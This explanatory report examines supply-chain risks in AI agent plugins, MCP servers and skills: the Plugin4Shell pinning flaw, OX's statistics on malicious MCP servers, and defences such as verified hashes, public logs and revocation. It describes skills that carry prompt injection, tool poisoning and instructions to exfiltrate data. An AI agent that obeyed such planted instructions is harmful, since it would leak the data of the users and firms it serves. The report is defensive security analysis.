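GitHub answered that its platform blocks the misleading names, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Their argument is stronger, because GitHub's documentation describes a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in its repository, and a user would reasonably expect that to hold wherever the repository is hosted.

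The check has to happen on the user's machine after the download, and only the agent's maintainers can add it there for all users. The marketplaces could have accepted only plugins on GitHub, but according to AIR, this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would do nothing about Gemini CLI, where the flaw worked differently.

Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes but don't mention this fix, and by 18 September none of the four vendors had published a security advisory. Silence was defensible in June, because describing the fix would have helped people attack the other three agents, but it became harder to defend once AIR had published. A firm that pinned Claude Code and read the notes before each update would have seen no urgent reason to install the version that made its other pins work.

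The episode also weakens Anthropic's argument to NIST that local tools are less worrying than remote ones because their version stays fixed. The argument still holds in principle, but for plugins in Anthropic's own coding agent, it depended on a check that was missing until June.

### Servers that were malicious from the start

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* gives the main figures from OX's November report, which covered 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. OX found a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It found that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure the publisher controls, where an outsider can't verify the code. It also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no clean version to compare them with.

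The 82% must describe servers that OX flagged, since otherwise most MCP servers would be malware. The magazine doesn't make clear whether the other two percentages describe only the flagged servers or all MCP servers. If they describe only the flagged ones, unflagged servers may be easier to trace and check.

A system that watches only for later changes could therefore catch at most 18 out of 100 flagged servers. The other 82 would show no change, and a firm that pinned one of them would be preserving the malicious version. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes an example from December, in which servers posing as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges launched malware on Windows before the agent had called any tool. Monitoring such a server's behaviour only after approving it would have started too late to prevent the launch.

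The figure probably understates later changes, though. OX watched for four months and may not have seen the first version of every server. Someone who first looked at the Paperclip clones on 12 July would have recorded them as malicious from the start. Changes on remote servers are also the hardest to see, so OX's count would include fewer of them. And the count treats all servers alike, although one popular server that turns malicious after two years could harm more people than dozens of fakes that hardly anyone installed.

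OX's figures are a good argument against paying for monitoring while neglecting the first review. They are a much weaker argument that the first review is enough, because AIR's skill and the Paperclip clones would both have passed that review.

### How often a firm would have to look again

Suppose an agent has 20 components, and each has a 5% chance of changing in any month, independently of the rest. Each one stays the same with probability 0.95. The chance that all 20 stay the same is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one changes is

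1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

| Components | Chance of at least one change in a month | Expected changes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 3 |
| 20 | 64% | 12 |
| 50 | 92% | 30 |

The 5% is an assumption, and many actively maintained projects release new versions more often than that. Changes also tend to cluster, for instance when a new revision of MCP leads many maintainers to update in the same week. Clustering would lower the chance of a change in a typical month without reducing the yearly total.

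A firm might manage twelve component reviews a year, but rechecking every affected pair would add 228 checks, because each changed component forms 19 pairs with the others. Few firms would do this, and those that can't keep up will either approve updates without reading them or stop accepting them.

Keeping a component unchanged also leaves its flaws in place. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install deprecated MCP servers that appeared in their training data, and that nobody is patching the serious flaws in those servers. Tests for unexpected change don't flag these servers because their code stays the same. Pinning a component to an approved version makes sense only if someone also follows reports of new flaws and updates the pinned version when a fix is released.

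As a compromise, a firm could wait a week before accepting any update, so that others have time to find the malicious ones. This would have worked against the attacker's PyPI packages, which outsiders caught within hours, but not against the Paperclip skills, which nobody reported for three weeks. Waiting would also delay security fixes, leaving the firm exposed for an extra week.

### What each remedy requires, and of whom

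| Remedy | Who must act | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh approval on change | The host's maintainers, to detect the change; the deployer, to review it | New behaviour behind an unchanged description |
| Verified hashes | The maintainers of the harness or coding agent | Remote servers, linked text and anything malicious from the start |
| Public logs | Registries and maintainers, to record every version; outsiders, to read the records | Code that a remote operator runs but doesn't record |
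| Revocation | Registries, to issue the notice; hosts, to disable installed copies | Copies under other names, and harm already done |
| Incident sharing | Whoever discovers the harm; everyone who receives the report | Anything nobody has discovered |

Verifying hashes should come first because it takes only a small change, which a few companies can make on behalf of all their users. Plugin4Shell resulted from one missing comparison, and Codex's maintainers added that comparison in a public change.

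Fresh approval takes more effort from deployers, and approval fatigue will soon set in if the harness asks about every new release. The harness could ask only when a change affects something the model reads or something the component can reach, and show the old and new text side by side. Someone still has to understand the text. Of the skills OX flagged, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 44% contained instructions to send data out, and none contained code that runs at installation. If an author added such an instruction, a hash would reveal the change but not that it was harmful.

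A public log lists every released version and its hash, and people can add entries but can't delete them unnoticed. Web browsers already use such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. For skills, a log would make it much harder for an author to give reviewers one version and customers another. Zenity had to reconstruct part of its timeline from Internet Archive snapshots, which a proper log would have made unnecessary. But the change of 11 July was visible in the attacker's public repository all along, so a log also needs people or programs to read it.

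Revocation is currently the weakest safeguard. Vercel and GitHub acted quickly on the Paperclip clones, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users still had to remove installed copies by hand. Zenity warns that the instructions may also survive in other repositories. A harness could check a list of revoked components each morning and disable any that are installed. Whoever controlled the list could then switch off part of the support firm's agent, so the firm might prefer a harness that stops the component and prompts an engineer to decide what to do next.

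Revocation also depends on news of the harm reaching the people who can act on it. SAFE, a set of incident-sharing guidelines proposed in August 2026, is meant to help with this. Zenity's report is an example of a useful notice because it lists the affected skills and packages, the addresses they contacted and the hashes of the files. With that list, the support firm could search its own records in an afternoon. If a notice said only that some skills on a registry had stolen passwords, the firm couldn't determine whether it was affected. Incidents can be shared only after somebody has found them, and Zenity found this one after the counters had passed 1.7 million.

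None of these remedies lets the support firm verify what the tracker vendor's server is running. The firm can send the same test request every day and compare the answers, but the server could answer correctly and still copy the data elsewhere. Only the vendor can tell for certain when its code changes. The firm can ask for advance notice in the contract, and it can send the vendor as little data as possible to limit the damage from a change it never hears about.

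### Evidence that would settle which remedies work

Registries could provide part of the answer from their own records. For every component they remove as malicious, they could publish when the first version appeared, when the harmful content arrived, when someone reported it and when the last known installed copy stopped running. OX's 82% could then be based on actual first versions and weighted by the number of users affected.

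The remedies need a trial because the published cases show only failures. Researchers could give four groups of volunteer firms the same 20 components and later change some of them in harmless ways that leave a marker. One group would rely on verified hashes, another on fresh approval, another on a public log with automatic alerts, and another on revocation notices. The trial should include all four kinds of change. A few components should carry the marker from the first day, so that researchers can measure how much a good record of changes helps when the original was already bad.

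The most informative results would be how many days each altered component kept running and how many hours staff spent on false alarms. If verified hashes stopped nearly every altered file and took almost no staff time, there would be little reason to ask deployers for more approvals of local components. If firms in the approval group accepted most of the planted changes, prompts should be relied on much less than they are now. The researchers should report results for remote servers separately, because a remedy could stop every altered file and still miss every change on a computer that the firm can't inspect.
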